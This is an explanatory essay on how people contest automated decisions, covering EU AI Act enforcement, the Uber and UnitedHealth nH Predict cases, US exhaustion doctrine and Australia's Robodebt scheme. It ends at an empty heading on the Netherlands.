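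Before deciding a case, the AI Office must show the company its preliminary findings and give it access to much of the file. The company can challenge the decision before the CJEU. The new articles give complainants no right to see the findings or the file. The AI Office may also close a case by accepting binding commitments from the company. Any fine goes into the EU's general budget. Complainants do get a published decision that names the company, which a claimant's lawyer could use as evidence in another forum.

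### Which systems the AI Office supervises

Article 75 now gives the AI Office sole charge of two categories of AI systems. The first is systems built on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, where the same company or corporate group made both the model and the system. The second is systems that are part of a very large online platform, such as Facebook or TikTok, or a very large search engine.

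National market surveillance authorities supervise nearly everything else. They also remain responsible for some systems that would otherwise fall into the first group. These include systems for critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and regulated products such as medical devices, as well as certain systems that police, border authorities and banks provide. The EDPS supervises the AI that the EU's own institutions use.

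The AI Office's exclusive role covers the provider, which develops a system and puts its name on it. The role covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same corporate group as the provider.

| System | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud score built without a general-purpose model | National authority | National authority |
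| Welfare tool built on another company's general-purpose model | National authority | National authority |
| Welfare tool built by the company that made the underlying model | AI Office | National authority, if a city uses it |
| AI built into a very large online platform | AI Office | AI Office, if the platform's own group provides the AI |

Two nearly identical welfare tools could have different supervisors, depending on who built them. If a large AI developer sold a city a tool based on the developer's own model, the AI Office would check the developer's work and a national authority would check how the city used the tool. If a small software company built the tool on the same model, the national authority would check both the company's work and the city's use of the tool.

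Lawmakers divided supervision this way because the Commission already supervises general-purpose models, and when one company makes the model and the tool, a single supervisor can look at both. The drawback is that some faults involve both the provider and the deployer, which different bodies supervise. For example, a developer might have told a city that officials must verify every payroll record before acting on a score, while the city assumed that the score already included this check. The AI Office would find that the developer gave proper instructions, and the national authority would find that the city used an approved tool, so someone would have to combine their findings to see the fault.

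The Commission also enforces the DSA, the law on online platforms, which should make it easier to supervise AI on the largest platforms. It starts with the risk assessments and audits that the DSA already requires. But according to the recitals, the explanatory part of the EU's AI regulation, officials should use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A company under suspicion has little reason to agree, so one team at the Commission may have to ask for documents that another team already holds.

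### How a national authority gets the AI Office to act

A national authority may be the first to hear that a system is harming people, even if only the AI Office can act against the provider. The authority can then send the AI Office a request through its country's single point of contact, the office each member state names for AI Act matters. The request must name the company, describe the facts, list the provisions the company allegedly broke and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion.

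The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and answer without undue delay and within four months. It says whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. If it goes ahead, it must keep the contact point informed of major developments and the outcome. The national authority must help in the meantime, and the AI Office can ask it to carry out inspections on its behalf.

The four-month deadline applies only to the answer, and an investigation can take far longer. If the request is refused, the national authority receives a statement of reasons but cannot take over the case. Article 75a also lets an authority that has only "reason to suspect" a breach send a request, but the sentence allowing this oddly contains no deadline. An authority that wants a guaranteed answer would be wise to send the fuller request.

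The AI Office must also keep national authorities informed. Before it bans, restricts, withdraws or recalls a system, it must notify the market surveillance authority of each country affected. It must inform the authority in the company's home country before an inspection and send that authority copies of information requests. If an investigation requires access to a public authority's data or AI system, the relevant national authority must assist, so the AI Office could not examine the city's records without involving one. On other matters it consults national authorities "where appropriate", and none of these duties gives them a veto.

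Reports of serious incidents may not reach the country where the harm happened. Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision report incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the authority in the provider's home country. If an Irish company's system wrongly refused people in Portugal, the AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority. The Portuguese authority might still receive the report under the general duty to cooperate, but an explicit rule would be better.

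### How equality and human rights bodies get documents

Market surveillance authorities mostly have a background in product safety. Equality bodies know more about discrimination but may be unable to see how a system works. Article 77 of the AI Act is meant to connect the two. It lets public bodies that enforce EU fundamental rights law obtain the documentation the Act requires when they need it for their work. If the documents are not enough to determine whether someone's rights were infringed, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

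The original article did not specify whom these bodies had to ask. The Commission proposed to send all requests through the market surveillance authority. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), one of nine bodies that Ireland had designated under Article 77, objected. IHREC's *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), a letter to the Irish government of 8 December, warned that the authority would become a gatekeeper that might delay requests, lack the staff to deal with them or filter what it passed on. IHREC also feared that a duty to assist market surveillance authorities would weaken the rights bodies' own authority, and it wanted these bodies to keep direct access to providers and deployers.

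IHREC's letter recommended a single national gateway for notifications and cooperation, because nine bodies might otherwise send a company nine versions of the same request, or each might wait for another to act. The dispute was therefore about whether rights bodies could still bypass the gateway when it was slow.

The final text keeps the market surveillance authority as the intermediary between rights bodies and companies but addresses several of the objections. The authority "shall grant" access and, if necessary, must get the documents from the provider or deployer without undue delay. It must supply them in accessible language and a machine-readable format. The authority and the rights bodies must cooperate closely and exchange information while respecting each other's powers and independence. According to the recitals, rights bodies also keep any power under other laws to demand information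 directly from a company.

That last point helps some bodies more than others. A data protection authority can already use the GDPR to order a company to hand over whatever it needs, so it loses little. An equality body whose national law gives it weak investigative powers has no other route. "Without undue delay" is also vaguer than the four months the AI Office has to answer a national authority. IHREC had asked for fixed time limits in its comments on draft guidance. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with other rights groups, calls the outcome "disappointing" and predicts that the indirect route will cause delays, especially for bodies that monitor the police and migration authorities.

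IHREC also opposed the Commission's proposal to stop requiring some providers to register in the public EU database of AI systems. These are providers that have decided their systems do not count as high-risk, although the systems operate in a high-risk area. IHREC objected that nobody could then verify whether they were claiming the exemption correctly. Lawmakers kept the registration requirement, but EDRi points out that these providers no longer have to publish their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. A market surveillance authority can still request the provider's assessment, but an equality body in a country where the system is sold may not learn that there is an assessment to request.

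### Duties that start in 2027 or later

The supervisors now have most of their powers, but few of the rules they were meant to enforce apply yet. The main duties for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The lawmakers' reasons for the delay include late technical standards and the slow creation of the national authorities that receive complaints under the Act.

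If a provider launches a high-risk system before the relevant date, the duties generally apply only once its design changes significantly. EDRi warns that this rewards companies for launching early. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The city in the housing benefit example could therefore run its existing fraud-scoring program for more than three and a half years before a market surveillance authority could hold it to the Act's standards on human oversight, unless someone redesigned the program first.

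The AI Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, but they probably do not cover an ordinary fraud score based on an incorrect payroll record. Until the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin, data protection authorities are better placed to act, because the GDPR's limits on automated decisions already apply.

### What a court and a regulator each added in the Uber cases

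Two groups of drivers challenged Uber in the Netherlands, where the company has its European headquarters. One went to court and the other complained to a regulator.

Uber had messaged four of the drivers who sued to say it was permanently closing their accounts for fraud. Uber argued that software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that two members of its risk team then reviewed the facts and decided. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this argument for three of the four. As BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains, Uber had not shown how the employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. The fourth had attended an interview before losing the account, which was enough to make real human involvement plausible.

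This gives claimants a practical test, because an employer or a benefits office can easily produce a protocol telling staff to consider all the circumstances but would find it harder to invent a conversation with the person concerned.

The court also ordered explanations. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) analyses this ruling and two others from the same day, all in cases that London drivers brought against Uber or its competitor Ola. The companies had to disclose the factors behind their decisions and, in aggregate, how much weight each factor carried. Trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. But the court limited the right to an explanation to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so the interviewed driver lost that claim as well. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and notes that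 Austria's regulator had read the right more broadly in 2020.

Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties to the drivers whose rights it had violated, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

The regulator's case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Under the GDPR, the authority where a company has its main European base leads the investigation, so the case went to the Dutch authority. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes how the French regulator helped analyse the evidence, commented on the draft decision and informed the complainants. The same complaint had already led to Dutch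 fines of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

The Dutch authority's third decision, dated 17 August 2026, fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case covered events from 2018 to 2022. The authority found that Uber's software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low, with no human involvement. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about this.

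The regulator thus addressed practices that the four drivers' lawsuit had not tested, including temporary suspensions and removals over ratings. It could also impose a penalty large enough to matter to a company of Uber's size. It based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the fine is the second-largest yet under the GDPR. Uber has appealed. It denies that it ever automated permanent removals, and considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

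None of the €825 million fine will compensate drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation for them. The decision came more than three years after the appeal court's ruling and about four years after the last events it covers. Uber has stopped the practices, but if they ended in 2022, the fine cannot have stopped them, although the investigation may have helped. Payment is also far from certain, since three earlier Dutch fines on Uber also remain unresolved, according to Rijo (2026) in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

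The drivers who went to court got an answer sooner, and some received money, but they had to bring their own case and the ruling applied only to their own accounts. The French drivers got an investigation of Uber's practices across Europe without having to prove how its software worked.

### When the president can dismiss the regulator

A regulator that can choose its cases is only as independent as the people who choose them. US law allowed the president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed one member, Rebecca Slaughter, in 2025 without alleging any of these. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with him in *Trump v. Slaughter*, ending job protection for the heads of US expert agencies.

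Agencies can still demand documents and bring cases after the ruling, but a commissioner now risks losing the job for investigating a company the president favours or software the president's administration promotes. This risk may influence officials even if the president never dismisses anyone, because they can avoid trouble by not opening a case. Outsiders would find that hard to detect and harder to challenge. US courts generally will not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, so victims usually cannot contest an agency's failure to act, although a company can contest a penalty.

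Presidential control seems a poor safeguard for people harmed by a system that the president wants to keep, because voters choose a president over many issues at once, and an investigation that never started is unlikely to be one of them. Supporters of presidential control argue that officials with this much power should answer to someone voters can remove. This is a serious point, since an independent regulator can also be lazy or too close to the industry it supervises.

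The GDPR requires European data protection authorities to be completely independent, and a government can dismiss an authority's members only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The AI Office, by contrast, is part of the Commission. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines it as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission. No national government can dismiss its staff, but the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States. Sterling reports that in April a State Department official called European fines on technology companies the "biggest single source of friction" in economic relations. The Dutch data protection authority could fine Uber without having a trade agreement to protect, whereas the Commission would have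 to consider how a similar fine might hurt its position in the next round of talks.

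## Which body hears a case first

Drivers who lost their Uber accounts could go to either a Dutch court or a data protection authority. By law, the man with the broken hip must go to his own health plan first and reaches a judge only much later. Rules like these determine how long people wait, and sometimes whether anyone with power over the software ever examines it.

### Five ways to route a case

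Under a fixed sequence, such as the Medicare appeal stages, a person must go through the review bodies in order. Less expensive reviewers can then correct the easy mistakes, and a court receives fewer cases, with the facts already on file. The sequence is hardest on people who argue that the rule itself is unlawful, because they may have to lose several times before they reach a judge with the power to agree with them.

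Exclusive jurisdiction gives one body sole charge of a type of case, as EU law gives the AI Office sole charge of some providers. That body can build expertise, and two authorities won't issue contradictory orders. But no other body can step in if it is slow or uninterested, and companies may spend months arguing about whether their case falls within its remit.

Free choice lets complainants avoid a body that is failing them. The GDPR goes further by letting a person complain to the regulator and sue at the same time. But free choice requires people to choose well. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, divide the search for redress into four steps. Finding the right avenue comes second, before collecting evidence, though they note that people often do both at once. Someone who doesn't know that a program scored their claim has little reason to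 think of a data protection regulator.

Referral puts less of this burden on the complainant. The body that receives the complaint passes the case, or one question in it, to a body better placed to answer, as the German court did when it asked the CJEU about SCHUFA's scores. But referral lengthens the wait, and complainants often cannot make the first body refer.

Lawmakers can also sort cases by the amount at stake or by the type of question. Medicare sets minimum sums for hearings and court cases, which reserves expensive review for larger losses. These thresholds measure what one person lost. If a faulty program costs 50,000 people $150 each, they lose $7.5 million in total, but none of them alone could meet the $200 minimum for a hearing. Sorting by type of question sends legal questions to judges and technical ones to experts. This works less well when a case depends on whether a score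 was reliable enough to justify a refusal, because that question is partly legal and partly technical.

### Why US courts make people finish their appeals

US judges enforce a fixed sequence through exhaustion, the rule that a person must finish earlier appeals before going to court. The leading case on its limits is the US Supreme Court's *McCarthy v. Madigan* (1992). John McCarthy, a federal prisoner, sued prison officials for money, alleging that they had ignored his medical needs after a back operation. The lower courts dismissed his suit because he had not used the prison system's grievance procedure.

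The Supreme Court gave two main reasons for exhaustion. It lets an agency correct its own mistakes in a field that Congress entrusted to it, and it saves judges work, since an appeal may settle the dispute or at least produce a useful record. The Court weighed these reasons against a person's interest in getting to court promptly. It said that interest may prevail when the appeal would harm the later lawsuit, for instance through unreasonable delay; when the appeal body cannot give an adequate remedy; or when the body is biased or has already made up its mind. McCarthy won because the grievance procedure could not award money and a prisoner could easily lose his claim by missing one of its short deadlines.

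Automated decisions could involve unreasonable delay, inadequate remedies and prejudgment. The average wait for a Medicare hearing in 2020 was almost four years, which looks like unreasonable delay. A reviewer who can restore one payment but cannot change the program has no adequate remedy for a complaint about the program. An official whose manager forbids overrides has in effect decided the case beforehand.

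But Congress can remove these exceptions. It did so for prisoners a few years after McCarthy won, and in *Ross v. Blake* (2016) the Supreme Court held that judges may not add exceptions to a statute that makes exhaustion mandatory. Prisoners need only use remedies that are "available", however, and the Court accepted that a procedure is not available if officials thwart people who try to use it. A claimant's lawyer therefore has to check whether the duty to exhaust comes from judges or from a statute and, if it comes from a statute, what exceptions the wording allows.

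### When a court waits for an expert agency

Under a related doctrine, primary jurisdiction, a court pauses a case it has the power to hear so that an expert agency can first answer a question the agency understands better. Unlike exhaustion, which concerns whether a claimant has come to court too early, primary jurisdiction applies to claimants who were entitled to go straight to court.

The standard example of a court letting an agency decide first is *United States v. Western Pacific Railroad* (1956). The army had shipped napalm bombs without their fuses, and the railroads charged the high rate for incendiary bombs. The Supreme Court held that the agency regulating freight rates should first decide whether bombs without fuses belonged in that category, because the answer depended on why the rate was high. The Court declined to set a fixed formula for when judges should wait.

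One agency can give every court the same answer, which helps when many courts hear cases about the same software. But the claimant may have to pay for two proceedings, and pausing the court case is pointless if the agency has no procedure for answering or takes years to do so. In the housing benefit case, a judge might reasonably want an expert body's view on whether the program's error rate was acceptable, but would not need one to decide whether the woman still had a job.

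### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days and then stopped. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that his family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate and other patients or their families sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth replaced doctors' judgement with nH Predict, a program that estimates a patient's needs from those of similar patients. They also allege that employees risked losing their jobs if they did not follow it.

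UnitedHealth insists that its medical directors make coverage decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). No court has yet decided whether this is true.

UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case because none of the patients had completed Medicare's appeals. When a plan cuts short care that has already begun, an independent quality organisation hears the first two stages of appeal, followed by a judge and then the Medicare Appeals Council. In *Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part* (13 February 2025), Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota agreed that the requirement to complete these appeals before suing applied. The patients said they were challenging how UnitedHealth made its decisions, not the refusals themselves, but he found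 the two "inextricably intertwined".

The judge then excused the patients from finishing the appeals process before suing. The Medicare statute requires a person to submit a claim, which all of them had done, but judges can waive the remaining steps. They consider whether the lawsuit is separate from the claim for benefits, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, and whether further appeals would be futile. Appeals courts disagree on whether a claimant must satisfy all three tests. The patients failed the first because they ultimately objected to losing coverage. They passed the second because some had gone without care, and later payment could not undo a worsening injury or a death.

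The judge relied on two allegations about UnitedHealth's conduct when considering futility. The company allegedly issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, so the patient had to start again. It also allegedly paid when a case neared the end of the process, so the patient never got the final decision needed to go to court. At this stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true. UnitedHealth still listed exhaustion among its defences when it answered the complaint in March 2025.

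The patients still lost five of their seven claims, because federal Medicare standards displace state law on the same subject. Their claims for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and a court can check whether the company kept that promise without applying Medicare's rules. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) thinks the ruling makes similar suits possible. Insurers could probably prevent such suits by future members by rewording the promise.

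The ruling did not discuss primary jurisdiction, and a court has little reason to wait for CMS on the surviving claims. Whether a doctor or a program made the decision is a question of fact that a court can settle using witnesses and emails. CMS would be better suited to decide whether nH Predict's estimates meet Medicare's standard for necessary care, but the judge dismissed the claims that raised such questions.

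The case has moved slowly since then. The judge refused to let UnitedHealth seek reconsideration, but confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the plan documents. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (*Order*, 2026) required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors, and how the company's AI review board oversaw it. The patients did not get the source code or the underlying data. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That fits the patients' account but does not show that the software caused the rise.

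In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a trial date of about 6 December 2027, four years after the suit began. That date may slip, because the court has since let UnitedHealth amend its defence and told both sides to propose new deadlines, according to a *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September. One of the patients, William Hull, has died while waiting for the trial, and *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) asks the court to let his executors take his place.

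In a similar suit, Humana, another large insurer, argued that patients had to finish a four-step appeal process before suing, McKnight's reported. But a federal judge in Kentucky let that case go ahead too in August 2025, according to MLex's *US judge allows class action claims over Humana use of AI* (2025).

### Thousands of copies of one mistake

Requiring exhaustion makes sense when mistakes are unrelated, because most of them can be corrected at the first stage. But software can make the same mistake thousands of times in a day. Suppose a faulty update wrongly stops 10,000 people's benefits, and 3,000 of them appeal to an office that can decide 500 appeals a month. The office receives six months of extra work at once, and people with unrelated complaints have to wait too. Reviewers also consider each file separately, so one may correct the mistake while another confirms it.

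An organisation may also be able to keep the common fault out of court at little cost by paying the few people who keep appealing. The inspector general found that 18% of refusals of skilled nursing care were appealed and 95% of those were reversed. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would leave only 90 people still appealing. If the insurer paid all 90 before the last stage, a court would have no final decision to review, and the 8,200 refusals that nobody had appealed would remain. The Lokken complaint puts the appeal rate at 0.2% and the reversal rate at about 90%, which would leave two people to pay. The inspector general's appeal rate seems more reliable, although it covers requests for admission to a facility and much of the lawsuit concerns care that insurers cut short.

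Whether UnitedHealth did this is for the court to decide, but the tactic would not be unusual. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes over AI and listed six kinds of institutional response, including restricting people's ability to complain and strategic concession or delay. They chose prominent, well-documented disputes, so the study does not show how common such responses are in ordinary ones.

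A challenge to the program as a whole may not fit into this sequence. A Medicare patient can appeal only after a plan refuses particular care, and a reviewer who thinks the program is defective can only grant that one patient the care. Judge Tunheim excused the Lokken patients from completing their appeals because of the harm they faced and the way UnitedHealth allegedly behaved during appeals, not because the appeals could not deal with the software. If another insurer used the same program but handled its appeals properly, its patients might have to complete them all before a court would consider the same complaint.

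The Supreme Court was more lenient in *Bowen v. City of New York* (1986). The Social Security Administration had used an unpublished policy to deny disability benefits to many people with mental illness. The Court let them sue as a group even though many had not finished their appeals, partly because they could not have challenged a policy they did not know about. A threshold hidden in software seems much the same as an unpublished policy. But *Bowen* will not help every claimant. Judge Tunheim distinguished it when he found that the Lokken claims were not separate from a claim for benefits.

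### Class actions and lead cases

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. It can include people who never appealed, and the organisation cannot end it just by paying the most persistent complainants. A US court must first certify the class, which requires, among other things, a question that has the same answer for every member. Whether UnitedHealth had a policy of following nH Predict could be such a question, but not whether each patient needed another three weeks of care, because that depends on the patient.

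The way lawyers get round this can change what the class could win. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) sets out a theory that all members overpaid for their insurance, because a program made decisions they had been promised doctors would make. An expert could calculate that loss without reviewing any medical files. But a partial premium refund would do little for a family that had paid for a year of nursing, and the patients also seek ordinary compensation as an alternative. The theory prompted UnitedHealth's new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally do not reopen prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

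Certification is also slow. The May timetable gave the Lokken patients until 31 December 2026 to request it. Another suit concerns software that allegedly let doctors at the insurer Cigna refuse claims in batches. In that case, a *Minute Order* (2026) schedules written arguments on certification until February 2027, three and a half years after the suit began.

A lead case is quicker to set up. A court or tribunal picks one or more typical cases, pauses the rest and applies the answer to them. In England, the rules of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals allow this. People in the paused cases can argue afterwards that the ruling should not bind them. If the lead case ends early, the tribunal must consider choosing another, which makes it harder for an authority to avoid a ruling by settling. However, a lead case normally helps only people who have already appealed, and a badly chosen one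 can mislead the tribunal. If it picked a claimant whose payroll record was correct, for example, it might miss the fault that had harmed the others.

In August 2025, UnitedHealth proposed something similar to a lead case. It asked the court to examine first whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases, and to allow wider requests for evidence only if those patients got past that stage. The court refused because this would cause delay and duplicate work, as Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports. The refusal seems right because evidence of a company-wide policy is more likely to be in training manuals and performance targets than in a handful of patients' files.

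### Who bears the loss during the review

Suppose the woman's housing benefit is €800 a month and her review takes a year. If payments stop during the review, she has to find €9,600 herself. If she then wins, the city repays her, but her landlord may already have evicted her. If payments continue and she loses, she owes the city €9,600, and it may never recover most of that from someone on a low income.

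Which arrangement does less damage depends on how often the contested decisions are wrong. If half of them are wrong and the city recovers a third of what it overpays, continuing the payments costs the city €6,400 in each case where the decision was correct, or €3,200 on average across all cases. Stopping the payments does less damage overall only if a claimant whose payments were wrongly stopped suffers less than €6,400 of harm that back payment cannot repair. The harm from an eviction could easily exceed that, especially if the city then has to pay for emergency housing.

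The choice also affects how fast the review goes. If 10,000 people's payments stop, the city holds on to €8 million for every month it delays. If their payments continue, it has a reason to hire more reviewers. One objection is that people with hopeless cases will appeal just to keep the money coming. US Social Security deals with this by making many of those who lose repay the money. Someone whose disability payments are ending because of medical improvement can ask to keep them during the early stages of an appeal, but normally has only 10 days to ask. People who open the letter late or are afraid of debt therefore go without payments while they appeal.

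Continuing payment during an appeal is harder to arrange for medical care. An insurer can keep paying for a nursing home stay that has begun, but if it refuses a stay in advance, there are no payments to continue. The Lokken family could claim back what it spent, but a patient who could not afford to pay has no bill to submit. Judge Tunheim noted that his court had found no irreparable harm in an earlier case where benefits continued during the appeal. An organisation that keeps paying therefore has a stronger argument that claimants should finish its appeals process before going to court.

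## How findings in single cases reach the system behind them

A tribunal that restores one person's benefit usually cannot make the agency look for other people who lost money for the same reason. If the fault lies in a rule that a computer applies to everyone, a tribunal can correct the mistake in two hundred cases while it recurs in hundreds of thousands of others. This is roughly what happened in Australia's welfare debt scheme known as Robodebt between 2016 and 2019.

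A ruling on one decision can change the program behind it only if other people can read the ruling and someone notices that it fits a pattern. The agency then has to follow the ruling in similar cases, or appeal it so that a higher body settles the question. If the agency does neither, somebody else needs the power to stop the program. Oversight of Robodebt failed at each of these points. It also failed, for partly different reasons, in a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits in the same decade.

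### How income averaging produced false debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services (DHS) checked the earnings people had reported against tax records. The program divided a person's annual income by the 26 fortnights in a year. If the average was higher than the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, DHS assumed the person had hidden the difference, unless they could show otherwise.

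Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. While on the benefit, he truthfully reports no earnings. The program spreads his annual earnings of A$26,000 evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, he seems to have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. DHS would demand A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, although he owes nothing.

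Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings. *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026) reports that DHS's own data showed fewer than one in ten of its clients had steady earnings. Terry Carney, a law professor, sat part-time for nearly forty years on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals. *Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018) points out that before Robodebt, only 7% of mismatches with tax records led to a debt. Under the new scheme, people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes for earnings as far back as 2010. DHS raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people.

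In 2014, before the scheme started, the Department of Social Services (DSS), which is responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The paper that asked ministers to approve the scheme in March 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a DHS manager, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled DSS officials about averaging while they were preparing the paper.

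### Tribunal rulings that stayed private

DHS's own reviewers caught few problems. Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020) reports that 1.1% of debts went through a formal internal review. Reviewers often applied averaging again.

People who persisted could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Its first tier conducted merits reviews, so it could cancel a debt or tell DHS to recalculate it from real fortnightly earnings, but it could not tell DHS to stop averaging everyone else's income. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister told parliament that tribunal members started questioning the method in 2016. InDaily (2023) reports that Carney ruled against averaging in five cases, including one on 8 March 2017. He held that an average was not enough evidence of a debt, and that people on benefits did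 not have to produce payslips to disprove one.

Carney counts 220 such rulings in an article by the University of Sydney (2023), or one for about every 3,600 false debts. Hardly anyone outside the cases knew about them, because first-tier hearings and rulings were private. The Law Society Journal explains that an appeal to the second tier would have led to a public ruling, but DHS never appealed. Carney testified that it had normally "rapidly appealed" when a ruling threatened a major policy. By accepting each defeat, DHS lost only the debt in that case and could keep using the same method. Patients suing UnitedHealth allege a similar tactic.

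The secrecy also affected the tribunal, as DHS did not tell all members about the earlier rulings. The Canberra Times reports that 114 rulings accepted averaging. In early 2017 the tribunal directed DHS to explain in writing why the scheme was lawful, but according to Austaxpolicy this produced no legal basis for it.

Some of this may have been neglect rather than tactics. Neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal rulings or bringing important ones to senior officials. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch had not read a key ruling against averaging, and that she told the inquiry nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Her branch had 400 people, so each would have had to read about 33 decisions a year, and they could have started with the cases DHS had lost.

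### What the Ombudsman missed in 2017

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who could only recommend changes, began investigating Robodebt as a whole in January 2017, after a media outcry. DHS paused the program while it made improvements. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the program was operating consistently with law and policy, and DHS restarted it.

DSS had given the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice together with newer advice that supported the scheme. It falsely said that the plan had changed in between, and withheld the instructions behind the 2014 advice, which would have shown that it had not. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It could not refer her or Withnell to prosecutors because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court. It cleared the other four people it investigated,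 including the former prime minister Scott Morrison.

Deception only partly explains the failure. Two conflicting legal opinions were a good reason to get a third, independent one. The Ombudsman could also have tried to have the question referred to the tribunal, as the Ombudsman Act allowed, and a public answer in 2017 might have spared many people harm. Instead, DHS got a favourable finding about the whole scheme to cite against the tribunal's unfavourable findings about single debts, which the public could not read.

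### How one court case ended the scheme

A court could publicly declare the method unlawful, but only if somebody sued and the case continued until judgment. Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, first represented Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. The government dropped her debt after she sued, which left the court with little to decide.

Victoria Legal Aid's next client was Deanna Amato. According to its *Explainer* (2019), DHS had sent its letters to her old address, added a penalty when she did not reply, and seized her tax refund to pay a A$2,754 debt she knew nothing about. The government gave up this debt too but refused to pay interest on the money it had taken, and the University of Sydney article suggests that the case went ahead only for that reason. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law.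 The government then conceded the case, and on 27 November the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to.

Those orders covered only Amato's debt, but they were public, and the government could hardly defend thousands of other debts based on the same calculation. It stopped relying on averages alone, and in May 2020 it promised refunds of more than A$700 million. Government News reports that Stuart Robert, the minister, admitted that a debt based on averaged income was "not sufficient under law". Carney had reached much the same conclusion more than three years earlier.

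A class action dealt with everyone's losses at once. The government settled it in 2020 for A$1.2 billion (The New Daily, 2023), mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, he said the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's rulings or appealing them. A further settlement in 2025 cost A$548.5 million. The class action reached far more people than the tribunal had, but it started only when the scheme was nearly over.

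### What a public inquiry can add

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, could compel officials and ministers to testify and hand over documents. It could therefore put together what the other bodies had seen only in part: the 2014 advice, the private rulings, the paper for ministers and the correspondence with the Ombudsman. It made 57 recommendations and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

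But a royal commission cannot order an agency to do anything, and a government has to set one up. This one began in August 2022, nearly three years after the Amato orders and three months after voters replaced the government that ran the scheme. A government is unlikely to commission an embarrassing inquiry into a program it wants to keep.

### What the law and the model did in the Netherlands

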